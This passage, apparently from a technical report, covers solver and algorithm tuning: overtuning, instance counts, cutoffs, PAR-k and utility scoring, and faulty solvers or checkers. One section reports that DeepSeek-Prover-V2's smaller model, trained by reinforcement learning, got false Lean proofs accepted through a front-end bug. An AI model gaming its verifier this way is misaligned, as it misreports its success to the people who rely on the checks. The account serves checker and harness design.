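They applied this measure to published data from seven large studies. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, 70% (including those) lost less than a tenth of the available gain, and about 10% showed severe overtuning. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches were affected and over 15% were severely affected. These figures exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning barely improved the test score, because the ratio is unreliable when the available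 gain is close to zero.

All of these data come from tuning the hyperparameters of machine-learning models, where the score is prediction error. They don't show how often overtuning occurs with SAT or integer-programming solvers, whose runtimes can differ by orders of magnitude between instances. Anastacio's results for solvers are more reassuring, though they cover only 20 benchmarks.

The causes of overtuning that Schneider and colleagues identify are more likely to apply to solvers than the percentages are. They analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. Longer searches were more likely to overtune, though the effect levelled off. Using 5,000 data points instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by about 47%, and scoring each configuration on 25 splits of the data instead of one cut them by about 38%. We would expect both reductions from the selection formula, since more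 data and more splits make the scores less noisy.

Tuning can be worth continuing even if it causes some overtuning. Schneider and colleagues compare two searches. The first tries one configuration and ends with a test error of 0.35. The second tries ten and ends at 0.22, having replaced an earlier leader whose test error was 0.20. Only the second search has overtuned, but it still gives the better result.

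### How many instances are enough

Learning theory gives a number of training instances that is enough to rule out a large gap. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, assume that all instances, past and future, are independent draws from one unknown distribution. They also assume that the cost of a run lies between 0 and some maximum H. Let ε be the largest acceptable gap and δ the acceptable probability of failure. It is then enough to have

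m ≥ c(H/ε)²(d + ln(1/δ))

training instances, where c is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training average of every configuration is then within ε of its true average. The configuration with the best training average is therefore within 2ε of the best one available.

The pseudo-dimension d measures how flexible the set of configurations is. It is the largest number of instances that can each be given a target runtime so that every pattern of meeting and missing the targets occurs under some configuration. Since d instances have 2^d patterns and each pattern needs its own configuration, a set of k configurations has a pseudo-dimension of at most log₂ k.

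For a finite set, a standard argument replaces the unknown constant with an explicit formula:

m ≥ (H²/2ε²) ln(2k/δ).

A thousand configurations need about 4,800 instances if the cutoff is 300 seconds, timeouts carry no extra penalty, the gap is to be at most 10 seconds and the chance of failure is 5%. The 10^37 configurations of CPLEX in the ParamILS experiments need about 40,000. That is only about eight times as many, because the number of instances depends on the logarithm of k. If runs are scored by PAR-10, however, H rises from 300 to 3,000 and both instance counts become a hundred times as large.

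These numbers are far above what people use in practice because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution. Apart from the allowance for failure, the formula is the earlier one for the selection effect, with s replaced by H/2, the largest standard deviation that a cost between 0 and H can have. Fewer instances are enough when runtimes vary less, as they often do in practice.

Parameters such as a restart rate can take infinitely many values, so counting configurations doesn't work for them. Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2019) address this case in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* A tiny change to a parameter can greatly alter a solver's runtime, but for many algorithms the parameter space divides into a limited number of regions. Within each region, performance on a given instance is constant or follows a simple formula. The number of instances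 needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of boundaries between regions. The guarantee covers all configurations at once, so it holds however a person or program searched for the parameters.

Prasad and Sharma (2026), in *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming*, apply the method to PDLP, an algorithm for problems with linear constraints and no whole-number requirement. The commercial solver Gurobi and several other products include versions of PDLP. Prasad and Sharma study two parameters that open-source versions fix at 0.5 and 1, and they prove that the number of instances needed to tune them grows only polynomially. In their experiments the best values differed greatly between kinds of problem, so a guarantee for one kind does not carry over to another.

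Generated code requires far more training instances. A program of 1,000 bytes can take up to 2^8,000 forms, so with the same figures as before the formula gives about 2.5 million instances. *Data-driven Algorithm Design (2020)*, a survey by Balcan, points out that a sufficiently complex family of algorithms can memorise the solutions to its training instances. A program that does this has a perfect training score but may be useless on other instances.

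All these guarantees assume that the training and test instances are drawn independently from the same distribution. The distributions differed in the Lingeling benchmark, where the test formulas were harder than the training formulas. They also differ when a company's products change, because next year's formulas won't resemble the ones used for tuning. Near-copies violate independence, so 500 formulas from one chip design may carry little more information than 50. When the assumption fails, the guarantees don't hold, however many instances there are.

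### Splitting the instances

In practice people rely less on these bounds than on a direct test with held-out instances. The procedure that Eggensperger and colleagues recommend has four steps:

1. Split the instances into a training set and a test set before tuning, and do not run anything on the test set yet.
2. Run the tuner several times on the training set. Each run will usually return a different configuration.
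3. Compare these configurations on the training set and keep the best one.
4. Run that configuration and the default on the test set, and report both results.

Running all the tuned configurations on the test set in step 4 and reporting the best uses the test set to choose the winner, so luck inflates the score again. Suppose ten tuner runs return ten equally good configurations, and the test set has 25 instances with a standard deviation of 50 seconds. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will look about 15 seconds faster than it is. A larger test set makes the error smaller but does not remove it. The same bias builds up more slowly if someone sees a disappointing test result, changes the parameter ranges, tunes again and reuses the test set, because the test results are then guiding the search.

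Choosing the winner on the training set also has a weakness, because the tuner has already used those instances. Anastacio notes that it is common practice because a tuner often runs only some of the training instances during its search. The alternative, a third set used only to choose among the tuned configurations, gives a fairer choice but leaves less data for tuning. Schneider and colleagues cite a large machine-learning study by Julien-Charles Lévesque in which the final results got worse with this approach.

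Evaluating a tuner, rather than one configuration, requires knowing what a typical user would get from it. Anastacio ran most tuners 24 times on each benchmark, then repeatedly drew eight of the results at random and kept the one with the best training score from each draw. The result with the best training score overall appears in a third of the draws, so it has less influence on the evaluation than if it were the only one reported.

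Eggensperger and colleagues suggest that 50 training instances may be enough if they are very similar, and recommend at least 300, or better more than 1,000, if they are varied. With a limited number of runs, it is better to use more instances than to repeat each one with several seeds. Suppose there are n instances and r seeds for each. If b² is the variance between instances and w² the variance between seeds on the same instance, the variance of the average is

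b²/n + w²/(nr).

If the total number of runs, nr, is fixed, increasing n shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Extra seeds are therefore worth using mainly when no more instances are available. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend extra seeds for the test set in the same situation.

The split should also match the intended use. A random split draws both halves from the same collection, so it can show whether the tuner was lucky with its sample but not whether the gain will hold when the problems change. A chip maker that wants a faster solver for next month's formulas can tune on older formulas and test on the most recent month's. It should also keep all formulas from one design on the same side of the split, or the test set will contain near-copies of training formulas. Even a careful split won't detect a configuration that is fast only on the tuning machine, because both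 sets run on that machine.

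## How time limits and penalties shape what the tuner finds

Splitting the instances carefully guards against lucky results, but the tuner still optimises the score it is given, and a runtime score depends on the cutoff. Every runtime study needs a cutoff because some runs would never finish. The cutoff and the penalty for missing it also determine how much speed on easy problems can make up for a failure on a hard one.

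### The cutoff is part of the objective

Suppose configuration A solves ten instances in 90 seconds each. Configuration B solves nine of them in 10 seconds each and never solves the tenth. Their scores, where lower is better, are:

| Cutoff | Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | PAR-2 | 90 | 29 |
| 100 seconds | PAR-10 | 90 | 109 |
| 80 seconds | PAR-2 | 160 | 25 |
| 80 seconds | PAR-10 | 800 | 89 |

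With the 100-second cutoff, B has the better PAR-2 score and A has the better PAR-10 score. With the 80-second cutoff, A solves nothing and B has the better score on both. Neither result involves cheating, since all the answers are correct and all the times are accurate.

For any cutoff κ above 90 seconds, A scores 90 and B scores (90 + kκ)/10, where kκ is the penalty in seconds for one unsolved instance. A has the better (lower) score when kκ is more than 810, which is true under PAR-10 for any cutoff long enough for A to finish, but under PAR-2 only for cutoffs above 405 seconds. A tuner minimising PAR-2 with a 100-second cutoff should therefore return B, even if the user needs all ten solutions.

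Scoring by the median runtime would avoid the penalty, but it ignores how badly the slower half of the runs went. When Hutter and colleagues tried it in early experiments with ParamILS, they got configurations that timed out on a large share of the instances, though always less than half, and they settled on PAR-10 instead.

The cutoff can also change the ranking of real solvers. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, rescored the 2023 SAT Competition, which used PAR-2 and a limit of 5,000 seconds. The winner would have stayed first with any limit above about 1,000 seconds, but the fourth-placed solver would have won with most shorter limits.

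### Stopping slow runs early

Tuners rarely let every run continue to the full cutoff, because most of the configurations they try are bad. ParamILS introduced a shortcut called adaptive capping. In its simplest form, it compares a new configuration with the current best as follows:

1. Add up the time that the current best took on a fixed list of instances.
2. Run the new configuration on the same instances, one after another, and keep a running total of its time.
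3. Limit each run to the time that remains before the new total exceeds the old one, or to the ordinary cutoff if that is shorter.
4. Discard the new configuration as soon as its total exceeds the old one.

Suppose the current best configuration took 10 seconds in total on 100 instances. If a new configuration is still working on its first instance after 10 seconds, the tuner can stop and reject it, because its total time will be longer. This form of capping gives the same result as running everything to the end, so it introduces no bias.

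ParamILS also has a more aggressive form, which stops any configuration whose total exceeds twice that of the best found so far. If it stops both configurations in a comparison, the one that solved more instances wins. Neither becomes the overall best, but the search continues from the winner, which can steer the search towards configurations that do well only on easy instances.

Suppose the best configuration so far needs 10 seconds for 100 instances, so the limit is 20 seconds. Configuration P takes 0.1 seconds on each of 99 instances and 1,000 seconds on the other one, while Q takes 0.5 seconds on every instance. Q would finish all 100 in 50 seconds and P would need about 1,010, but Q solves only 40 before the limit. If the instances are in random order, P has a roughly 60% chance of solving more than 40 before it reaches the hard one, in which case the search continues from P.

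Newer methods also include rules for choosing which instances to run. Anastacio tested several, one of which scores each instance by how well it separates good configurations from bad ones, divided by its mean runtime. Depending on the benchmark, such rules let the tuner reject a poor configuration between 5 and 3,000 times faster than random selection did. Adding the best rules to SMAC nearly doubled the improvement from tuning in two of five experiments. Dividing by runtime favours instances that run quickly, so a configuration that is good only on slow ones might be rejected too early. Wrongly accepting a configuration is less likely, because it has to run on every instance already used for the current best before replacing it.

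People can introduce a similar bias by hand when they remove instances that time out under every configuration. Such instances do not help the tuner compare configurations, but Eggensperger and colleagues warn that removing them biases the training set towards easy instances. They recommend choosing instances and a cutoff so that the starting configuration solves roughly 75% or more of the training set, while keeping the set representative of later problems. These two aims conflict when the later problems are hard. For benchmarks, Eimer and colleagues recommend a mix of difficulties, since results from only very easy and very hard problems may be inconclusive.

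Keeping hard instances does not help much if the score doesn't reflect progress on them. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, an integer-programming solver with its default configuration reached the 1,800-second limit on 211 instances. Their language-model tuner, which tunes the solver for one instance at a time, got 25 of these to finish. The other 186 counted as 1,800 seconds both before and after tuning. The measured speedup for the whole group was only 1.14 times. But the average gap between the best plan found and the best proven bound shrank from 14.45% to 8.40%, and a score based only on time would have missed most of that improvement.

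### Tuning on easy problems for use on hard ones

Sometimes the problems that matter are too slow to tune on. Styles, Hoos and Müller wanted to speed up LKH, a program that looks for short round trips through a list of cities (*Automatically Configuring Algorithms for Scaling Performance*, 2012). On trips with several thousand cities, its default configuration could take hours. ParamILS needs thousands of runs, so a single tuning experiment on such problems could have taken a year.

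They instead tuned LKH on small problems that the default configuration solved in 1 to 52 seconds. They ran ParamILS 300 times, for 24 hours each, and tested the resulting configurations on 3,192 harder problems. They also tried problems of intermediate difficulty, which took the default 350 to 580 seconds, both for tuning and for choosing among the tuned configurations. The table shows typical PAR-10 speedups over the default, given 100 days of computing time. A value below 1 means the tuned configuration was worse than the default.

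| Tuned on | Winner chosen on | Speedup on the problems used to choose | Speedup on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | easy | 4.88 | 0.61 |
| easy | intermediate | 1.98 | 1.71 |
| intermediate | intermediate | 2.08 | 0.97 |

Choosing configurations by their performance on easy problems became more harmful as the search continued. With 20 days of computing time, the speedup was 3.26 on the easy problems and 0.76 on the hard ones. More runs of ParamILS meant more chances to find a configuration that did very well on easy problems and badly on hard ones.

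Tuning on easy problems was still useful, because some of the 300 configurations were much faster on the hard problems, the best by 3.19 times. These configurations were hard to recognise, but choosing among the 300 on fresh problems of intermediate difficulty identified them fairly well. Using the intermediate problems for both tuning and choosing worked less well, perhaps because each trial took longer and the final choice relied on problems the tuner had already used.

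Styles and Hoos (2013), in *Ordered Racing Protocols for Automatically Configuring Algorithms for Scaling Performance*, point out that speed on the easy LKH problems was negatively correlated with speed on the hard ones. A perfect tuner using the easy problems would therefore have found none of the configurations that did well on the hard ones. They add that tuning on hard problems with a strict cutoff is a poor alternative, because it can leave the tuner without guidance, as happened with lpsolve on the knapsack problems.

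Their improved method runs the tuned configurations on intermediate problems, from easiest to hardest, and drops those that fall significantly behind. With 100 days of computing time, it raised the typical LKH speedup from 2.10 to 2.29, the same as always choosing the best tuned configuration. But better selection doesn't help when all the candidates are poor. When SMAC tuned CPLEX on easy versions of a woodpecker conservation problem, the configuration chosen after 40 days typically had a speedup of 0.79 on the hard versions, and always choosing the best candidate would have given only 0.95.

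For CPLEX on the grizzly-bear problems, tuning and choosing settings on easy instances usually worked, with a typical speedup of about 1.6 times on hard instances. Whether easy instances are a good substitute for hard ones depends on the solver and the problem, so anyone who relies on them has to test the result on at least some hard instances.

### Scoring a runtime by how useful it is

PAR-k combines the user's priorities with the experimenter's time limit in one number. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) proposes stating the priorities directly, as a utility function that gives the value of an answer after t seconds.

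Suppose two algorithms are each run on 100 integer programs. The first solves 99 of them in a second each and is still working on the last after ten days. The second works on each for ten days and solves none. Almost everyone would choose the first. But if the first would need 100 years for the last problem, and the second would finish each problem soon after the tenth day, the first has a mean runtime of about a year and the second about ten days. The mean favours the second algorithm because it includes waits that no user would tolerate.

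Graham and colleagues derive the utility function from six axioms about a user's preferences. The first four adapt the standard theory of choice under risk:

- Transitivity: a user who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Monotonicity: between two gambles on the same two algorithms, the user prefers the one with the higher chance of getting the better algorithm.
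- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: replacing each possible runtime with a gamble that the user finds equally good does not change how good the algorithm is overall.
- Eagerness: a certain runtime of t seconds is at least as good as any algorithm that always takes t seconds or longer, and at least as bad as any that never takes longer than t.
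- Relevance: solving the problem before the deadline is strictly better than failing to.

Let κ now be the time at which the user must give up. For each runtime t below κ, let p(t, κ) be the probability that makes the user indifferent between getting a solution after exactly t seconds and taking a gamble that gives an immediate solution with probability p and no solution otherwise. This probability is 1 for an instant answer, never rises as t grows, stays above zero until κ, and is zero from κ onward. The axioms imply that the user should choose the algorithm with the highest average p. Any other valid utility function is p on a different scale.

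PAR-k fits this form. In their 2025 paper, Graham and colleagues show that ranking solvers by PAR-k is equivalent to ranking them by the average of

u(t) = 1 − t/(kκ) if t < κ, and 0 otherwise.

Just before the cutoff, an answer is still worth about 0.9 under PAR-10 but only 0.5 under PAR-2. The penalty also implies how much computing time a solution is worth. If a solution is worth v seconds of computing, a timeout uses κ seconds and loses v. PAR-k scores a timeout as kκ, so v = (k − 1)κ. With PAR-2 and a 5,000-second cutoff, a solution is worth 5,000 seconds of computing. Doubling the cutoff doubles that value, although the user's needs have not changed. With k = 1 a solution is worth nothing, which Graham and colleagues call ridiculous, since nobody would then run the solver.

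The utility function also depends on what the user knows about the deadline. If the deadline is fixed and finishing early has no benefit, the score is the share of instances solved in time. If the user knows only that κ₀ seconds will be available on average, Graham and colleagues recommend e^(−t/κ₀), which assumes as little as possible beyond that average. In the example with ten instances, a fixed deadline of 100 seconds gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.9. If the deadline is uncertain but averages 100 seconds, A scores e^(−0.9), or 0.41, and B scores 0.9 × e^(−0.1), or 0.81. B is then the better choice because A will often miss the deadline.

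The experimenter still has to stop the runs somewhere, but can now calculate where. To estimate the average utility to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to stop each run when its utility has fallen to ε/2 and to make

m = (ln(2/δ)/2) × ((2 − ε)/ε)²

runs. With e^(−t/100), ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 666 runs of at most 300 seconds each. The result holds even if the solver's mean runtime is infinite. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023), in *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, note that proving a good mean runtime takes far more experiments, because the tuner must rule out rare and extremely long runs.

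A tuner can also adjust the time limit as it runs. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration for Infinite Parameter Spaces* (Graham and Leyton-Brown, 2024) describes a procedure, COUP, that doubles the limit when the uncertainty from unfinished runs becomes large enough relative to the uncertainty from the limited number of runs. COUP also guarantees how close its choice is to the best configuration it has tried. The 2025 paper compares an improved version of COUP with SMAC on 80 combinations of solver and instance set. The two came within 10% of each other on 71, SMAC was ahead on five and COUP on four. However, the test runs stopped after 60 seconds, while the utility function reaches zero only after an hour. About 27% of the function's range lies between those two times, so the test could not detect differences there.

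### When users do not know their utility

Few users could say how much less an answer is worth after 200 seconds than after 100, and a wrong guess can lead them to choose a poor configuration. Graham and colleagues (2022) took 972 configurations of the SAT solver MiniSat, found the best one under each of four utility functions, and scored it under the other three. Swapping some of the functions lost less than 1% of the available utility, but in the worst case the chosen configuration achieved only 63% of it.

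One answer is that PAR-k has the same problem, since it is also a utility function and users usually take k from convention. In 2025 Graham and colleagues added a practical suggestion to check whether the uncertainty affects the choice of solver. If one solver has solved at least as many instances as another at every time, it is at least as good under every utility function. The winner of the 2023 SAT Competition outperformed the solvers in 8th and 16th place in this way. It also beat the solver in 21st place at all times beyond about ten seconds, so a user who doesn't care about differences below ten seconds can rule that solver out too.

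The choice between the winner and the fourth-placed solver depends on the time available. A user who expects to have more than 1,000 seconds should choose the winner. A user who doesn't know how much time they will have could choose the fourth-placed solver. It was never far behind the best at any time limit considered, whereas the winner was sometimes much worse at short limits.

The reply is convincing when someone is choosing between finished solvers and has all the runtimes. It is weaker for tuning, because the tuner discards most configurations after a few runs and needs some utility function to score them during the search. A user who is unsure which function to use can tune separately under two or three plausible ones and evaluate each result under the others, as in the MiniSat experiment.

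### Real deadlines, convenient cutoffs and altered limits

Optimising for a deadline is legitimate when the user really has one. In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission ran an auction to move radio spectrum from television to wireless internet. Each time the auction offered a station a price, a solver called SATFC had to work out whether a set of stations could fit into the remaining channels. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, 2017) describes how its developers used automatic configuration to assemble eight complementary algorithms that ran in parallel. When the solver ran out of time, the auction proceeded as if the stations did not fit. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) explains that if they did fit, the auction would buy a station unnecessarily or pay too much for one. A late answer was useless,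 so it made sense to give up speed on instances that would miss the deadline anyway.

Competition organisers choose a cutoff mainly so that they can run every entry with the computers they have. Tuning for that cutoff is within the rules, and the result is a valid competition score, but it is misleading as evidence that the solver is faster in general. Recomputing the scores with other cutoffs and penalties tests that claim. This usually needs no new runs, because a run that took 700 seconds would have timed out under a 500-second cutoff. However, a solver that schedules its work around the cutoff has to run again for each new one.

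Changing the time limit, or what counts as meeting it, is gaming. An integer-programming solver normally stops when its best plan is provably within a small percentage of the optimum. If the tuner can raise that tolerance from 0.01% to 5%, many more runs will finish in time, but with worse plans. Eggensperger and colleagues therefore advise against tuning the memory limit or any parameter that controls whether a run counts as successful. A user who is happy with plans within 5% can set that tolerance for every configuration, including the default, before tuning starts. A configuration can also gain an unfair advantage if its runs continue past the time limit unnoticed. The final test should use the same full time limit for every configuration, as Hutter and colleagues did with ParamILS, even if the tuner used shorter limits during its search.

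## Wrong answers that look like speed

A fair time limit does not guard against wrong answers. Most of the work in solving a hard problem is ruling out possibilities, so a bug that makes a solver skip some of that work usually makes it faster and improves its runtime score.

### Why tuning finds bugs

Many SAT solvers simplify a formula before searching. If a fault in this step throws away valid solutions, the solver has less to search and reports "unsatisfiable" sooner. If the fault loses some of the clauses instead, the solver can more easily find an assignment that seems to work. Eggensperger and colleagues found that bugs behind wrong results often shorten runtimes, at least on NP-hard problems such as SAT.

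PAR-10 counts a timeout as ten times the cutoff, which increases the reward for a wrong answer. Suppose a tuner uses 100 formulas and a 300-second cutoff, and one satisfiable formula times out, so it counts as 3,000 seconds. If a faulty configuration calls that formula unsatisfiable after one second, the average falls by almost 30 seconds. A correct configuration would have to save that much per formula on average to match it.

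Developers may never see these bugs, because they test their solvers mainly with default settings. The SAT solver Riss has 214 parameters and about 10^86 configurations, even when each numerical parameter is limited to a few values. A bug might appear only when three particular settings coincide, and 214 parameters form about 1.6 million groups of three. A tuner tries thousands of unusual combinations. If one configuration in a thousand is faulty, a random search over 5,000 of them has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999^5,000) of including at least one. The tuner keeps whichever configuration scores best, so a single faulty one that returns wrong answers quickly may win.

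Similarly, if the harness mistakes a crash for a finished run, the tuner will typically return a configuration that crashes quickly. Eggensperger and colleagues also found solvers that rounded the cutoff down to a whole number of seconds. Adaptive capping can lower the cutoff below one second, which such a solver rounds down to zero. Every new configuration then fails, including any that is better than the current best.

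They saw these kinds of bugs even in commercial solvers with dozens of person-years of development. Norbert Manthey and Marius Lindauer built a tool, SpyBug, that searches a solver's configuration space for bugs. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend running such a tool before tuning, if computing time allows, and then either repairing the solver or excluding the faulty settings.

### The Glucose case

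In 2012 Eggensperger and colleagues tuned the SAT solver Glucose for speed. They quickly found a configuration that seemed to set a new record on the industrial formulas from that year's SAT Challenge, a solver competition. When they checked with Glucose's developers, they learned that the configuration triggered a bug that made Glucose report some satisfiable formulas as unsatisfiable. The developers then fixed the bug.

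Nobody had intended to cheat. The tuner changed only parameters that Glucose's developers had made available, and it minimised runtime, as its users had asked. They wanted a faster solver and took the result to the people best able to find a fault in it. The mistake was to trust the solver's answers during tuning.

Eggensperger and colleagues later reconstructed the case with 12 runs of the tuner SMAC on Glucose 2.1, again without checking answers during tuning. They then scored the resulting configurations on test formulas in two ways. The first accepted every answer Glucose gave. The second gave a configuration the worst possible PAR-10 score, 3,000, if any of its answers was wrong. Between 300 and 3,000 seconds into tuning, the two scores diverged, with the first still improving and the second rising to 3,000. Less than an hour of tuning had therefore made a working solver unreliable while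 making it look faster, and testing on new formulas revealed this only when the answers were also checked.

Rejecting a whole configuration for one mistake, by giving it a score of 3,000, is safer than the more lenient rule in the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge, which counted a detected wrong answer as a timeout. With 100 formulas and a 300-second cutoff, a timeout adds 30 seconds to the average, so a configuration can still win if its speed on the other formulas lowers the average by more than that. For a chip maker, one false "no errors" could do far more harm than the time saved is worth.

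The checks also need to run during tuning. Checking only the final configuration would have exposed the bug in Glucose, but by then the tuner would have used much of its budget comparing faulty configurations. If the harness checks every run, the tuner can discard a faulty configuration at once.

### Checking an answer

Checking a satisfying assignment by substitution takes only one pass through the formula. The SAT Competition (2026) rules let a solver leave out some variables, as long as the values it gives make every clause true.

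For "unsatisfiable", the solver has to write a proof. Take a formula with four clauses: (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b) and (not a or not b). A proof can have two lines:

1. *a must be true.* The checker assumes that a is false. The first clause then requires b to be true and the second requires it to be false. This is a contradiction, so a must be true.
2. *No assignment works.* With a true, the third clause requires b to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. This is another contradiction, so the formula has no solution.

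The checker only follows forced values and never guesses, so it can be much simpler than the solver. Real proofs can have millions of lines. The SAT Competition provides formally verified checkers, which have been mathematically proved to accept only valid proofs.

In the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), writing proofs hardly slowed the solvers down. The problems resemble SAT, but the constraints are weighted sums such as 3x + 2y + z ≥ 4, where each variable is 0 or 1. Solvers had one hour per problem and could write up to 100 gigabytes of proof, and the checkers had five hours. One version of the solver RoundingSat solved 393 of the 492 problems in its track without writing proofs and 392 while writing them, but the checkers confirmed only 387 of those 392 answers.

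In the track where solvers had to find the best possible solution and prove that it was the best, requiring a confirmed proof changed which solver won. The table shows results on 585 problems for the top five solvers that wrote proofs.

| Solver | Problems solved | Solved with a confirmed proof |
|---|---|---|
| RoundingSat with Satsuma | 319 | 308 |
| RoundingSat | 318 | 317 |
| Exact | 297 | 262 |
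| RoundingSat-IHS | 283 | 281 |
| HitPBO-PL | 248 | 234 |

An answer without a confirmed proof may still be correct. Local-PB, which won both main tracks, does not appear in the rankings for solvers that write proofs. The organisers warn that they could not check every "unsatisfiable" or "optimal" answer, but they compared solvers' answers with one another and with known results from earlier years, and disqualified a solver from any category in which it gave a wrong answer.

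A tuner makes thousands of runs, so a full proof check after each one may take too long. A faster approach is to check every satisfying assignment and to include many formulas known to be satisfiable, so that a false "unsatisfiable" is obvious at once. Full proof checks can then wait until only a few candidates are left. If a missing proof counts as a failure, the tuner will also favour configurations that produce short proofs, which is useful only to people who need the proofs.

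### When the checker has a fault

A faulty harness can reject correct answers. Eggensperger and colleagues describe a published comparison of two tuners, GGA++ and SMAC, in which a typo in the code that read the solver's output for SMAC recorded every correct "unsatisfiable" answer as a timeout. About half the formulas were unsatisfiable, so SMAC was tuning for a different goal from GGA++ and the comparison was unfair.

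Wrongly accepting answers is more dangerous, because a search can exploit it. This happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of language models that write proofs for Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe training the models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. A proof earned a reward of 1 if it passed verification and 0 otherwise, so the training fitted the models' proofs to a fixed program, much as a tuner fits settings to a solver.

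The first version of the paper reported an "unexpected finding". The smaller model solved 13 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, that the larger one had not. Its proofs often used functions for the sizes of sets, and the paper presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

Lean users soon noticed that two of the printed proofs contained `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a theorem that fits. When the search fails, `apply?` fills the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean normally issues a warning. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) explains why there was no warning. Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, had a bug in its front end, which processes a proof before Lean's small trusted core, the kernel, verifies it. If a proof combined `apply?` with a certain change in the level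 of its types, the front end gave no warning and never passed the theorem to the kernel. The functions for the sizes of sets caused that change.

Rute counted at least three false proofs. DeepSeek's revised paper acknowledged that the smaller model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, according to the discussion thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, which Jiang (2025) started. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench's leaderboard, used a separate tool to check the 49 proofs behind the larger model's main result, and all passed.

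The smaller model can still produce such proofs. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran it on PutnamBench and traced each accepted proof back to its assumptions. Four accepted proofs relied on "sorry" with 32 attempts per problem, and eight did with 128. When a tree search guided the model, the counts were 11 and 19. They do not attribute the higher counts to the tree search, but more attempts produced more false successes with both methods.

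Rute points out that lean4checker, which rechecks theorems after Lean has stored them, would have missed the error on its own because Lean had never stored the false theorem. A command that lists a theorem's assumptions would have exposed the problem by returning an error that no such theorem existed. A harness therefore has to confirm that the required theorem is present and that every proof it receives is valid.

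The kernel can be faulty too. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a release note from Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, describes a kernel bug that a malicious program could use to get any false theorem accepted. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Kumar did this deliberately, and blind search is much less likely to find such a combination.

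Two checkers are most useful if the search has access to only one of them. Suppose each wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand and their errors are independent, so only one false proof in a million passes both. A search rewarded when both accept a proof can still find that rare case and produce more like it. If the search has no access to the second checker, nothing steers it towards that checker's errors, so the second checker should still catch about 999 in every 1,000 false proofs that pass the first.

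### Settings that change the question

A proof can also be valid but prove a statement that doesn't match the intended problem. Tsoukalas found that mistakes in the formal statements had made two of the 49 PutnamBench problems much easier than intended. With the statements corrected, the larger model's total fell to 47. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 398 defects that a machine could confirm across 13 versions of five other Lean benchmarks, though some versions share the same problems. Some statements had contradictory conditions, which made them trivial to prove because anything follows from a contradiction.

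Solver settings, such as the optimality gap at which an integer-programming solver may stop, can change the question in the same way. If the solver's best plan costs £1,040,000 and its proven lower bound is £1,000,000, the gap is 3.8% of the plan's cost. With a tolerance of 5% the solver stops there, but with 0.01% it might continue for hours. The speedup from a looser tolerance carries over to new instances, so testing for overtuning won't detect that the question has changed.

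A loose numerical tolerance can make an answer wrong in a less obvious way. These solvers work with rounded numbers, so they accept a value very close to a whole number where the model requires a whole number. Suppose y is 1 if a warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed, and the model limits shipments from the warehouse to 1,000,000 × y. With a tolerance of 0.00001, the solver can treat y = 0.00001 as zero, and the closed warehouse can still ship 10 units. If the tuner raises the tolerance to 0.001, the warehouse can ship 1,000. A checker will accept this plan if it applies the solver's tolerance, but will reject it if it rounds y to zero and recalculates the limit.

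If the tuner can raise the solver's memory limit from 4 gigabytes to 64, it may choose a configuration that fails on the user's computer. A parameter for how many learned clauses to keep within a fixed limit is different, because it affects only how the solver uses the memory it has. The harness should enforce the limit itself, since Eggensperger and colleagues found solvers that ignored the limit they received.

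Relaxed floating-point flags change the arithmetic in a compiled program. GCC's -Ofast, for example, lets the compiler regroup sums as if rounding did not matter. In double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Regrouping helps here, but some programs calculate the rounding error of each addition so that they can correct it later. In exact arithmetic that error is always zero, so the compiler may remove the correction. The program then runs faster but gives less accurate results. Reduced precision in GPU code raises the same problem.

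Eggensperger and colleagues say that the configuration space should never include a parameter that changes the meaning of the problem. One way to apply this rule is to ask, for each parameter, whether any of its values could make the harness accept an answer that the user would reject. If so, the user should hold that parameter constant during tuning.

### When users accept less accuracy

People can still choose speed over accuracy under this rule. A delivery company whose demand forecasts are off by 10% may be happy with plans within 2% of the best possible cost. It can fix the tolerance at 2% for every configuration, including the default, and tune the other parameters. Suppose the default takes 600 seconds with a tolerance of 0.01% and 200 seconds with 2%, and the tuned configuration takes 100 seconds with 2%. Tuning has made the solver twice as fast, not six times as fast, because the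 drop from 600 to 200 seconds comes from accepting worse plans.

The rule is too strict when the user's accuracy requirement doesn't correspond to a single setting. An engineer might accept any simulation result within 0.1% of the correct value. Some programs meet that standard with -Ofast and others don't, so banning the flag would rule out some harmless speedups. The engineer could instead let the tuner choose the flag, and have separate code compare each result with one from a version compiled without it. That code would reject any configuration whose error exceeds 0.1%. The tuner could then change the arithmetic but not the accuracy standard. The check covers only the inputs the engineer tests, so it can miss larger errors on unusual ones.

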